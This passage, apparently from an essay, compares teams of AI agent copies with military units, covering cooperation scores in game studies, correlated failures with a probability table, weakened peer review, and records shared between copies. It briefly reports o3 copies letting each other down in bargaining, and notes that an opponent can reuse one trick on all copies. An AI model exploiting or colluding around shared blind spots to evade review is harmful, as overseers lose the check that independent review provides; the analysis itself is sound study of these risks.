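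These models all date from 2025, so their exact scores are little help in predicting how current models would behave. Yadav and colleagues also did not test teams that mixed different models, so they cannot say whether o3 would have bargained less with other models than with copies of itself.

A new release can also change how readily copies cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games and found similar scores for coordination but very different ones for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. OpenAI's small models had cooperated about half the time a few generations earlier, while Google's became more cooperative. If a firm upgraded half its agents,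 it would no longer have a team of copies, and the two halves might treat each other quite differently.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose a firm runs 100 agents and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, at least one agent fails 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but usually only one or two do. Four or more fail together less than 2% of the time. If the agents always make the same errors, failures occur only 1% of the time, but then all 100 agents fail. The average number of failures is one in both cases.

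| How the errors arise | At least one agent fails | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|
| independently | 63% | practically never |
| half from a shared cause | 40% | 0.5% |
| entirely from a shared cause | 1% | 1% |

Shared errors are better when one failure ruins everything. If 100 parts of a program all have to work, for example, the whole job succeeds 99% of the time with shared errors and 37% of the time with independent ones. If the firm can repair a few failures but could not survive 100, independent errors are much safer, as they would have been for Prussia's generals at Jena.

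Checking also loses much of its value when agents share errors. If each agent misses one problem in 100 and their errors are independent, an agent and its reviewer both miss a given problem one time in 10,000. If they share all their errors, the review catches nothing and the rate stays at one in 100. The firm would also get less warning, because it would see no small failures before the large one.

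*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes a simulation in which teams of language models guard a perimeter against intruders. Losing messages at random changed the share of intruders who got through by no more than two percentage points. But when nobody had warned the guards about disguises, intruders disguised as birds fooled both the cheap model and the near-frontier one. Since two different models made the same mistake, a firm that mixes models may gain less independence than it hopes for.

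Real copies fall between the first and last rows of the table, since they see different inputs and make some random errors of their own. But an opponent can look for the errors they share. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on most of the others, and the opponent can keep using it until somebody changes the model or its instructions.

### Soldiers and copies

Some military problems carry over to copies because they were never caused by differences between the men. Even if the same person had sat in every seat over Iraq, the fighter pilots would not have known what the radar crew knew. Copies working on different parts of a project also don't know what the others know unless they are told, as Tessera and colleagues found when they cut off messages between them.

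Practical drift could also affect copies, perhaps faster than it affected pilots, because a copy can handle far more cases in a week. A copy that has spent weeks on billing will have different notes and shortcuts from one that has spent weeks on security. Each might act as if the other worked the same way, much as GPT-5.2 relied on a convention that did not exist.

A method can also stay in use after the conditions it suited have changed. A model's weights reflect the world at the time of its training, so all its copies go out of date at the same time. A firm can replace them far more quickly than Prussia could re-educate its generals, but first somebody has to notice that the old method no longer works.

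In other respects copies have large advantages. Much of what armies did to soldiers was meant to keep frightened men in the line. Copies need not feel fear or want to go home, so they would not need file closers, threats of punishment or companies of neighbours. They can still let each other down, as o3 did, but a plain instruction or a small incentive fixed a good part of that in an afternoon, while armies spent years building discipline.

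Armies had to train every man and lost many in battle, while a developer trains a model once and can replace a lost copy immediately. A firm can also copy an experienced agent and all its records, which would give the firm experience on demand, something Clausewitz thought no general could have. The Union Army could not identify its good captains in advance, but a firm could test a hundred differently prepared agents and put copies of the best one in every post.

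The American replacements of 1944 knew their weapons but not their comrades or the ground. A new AI copy can read the complete notes of the copy it replaces, which removes much of this difficulty. Reading every copy's notes is harder, because if 100 copies each write a report and read all the others, that makes 9,900 readings in total. Summaries are quicker to read but leave things out, and whoever writes them has to guess what will matter.

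Sharing records also makes copies more alike again. Ten agents that have read the same notes are more likely to understand one another's messages, but they are also more likely to choose the same task and believe the same false report. A firm would have to decide what every copy should know and where copies should differ, much as the British army did for its platoons in 1917.
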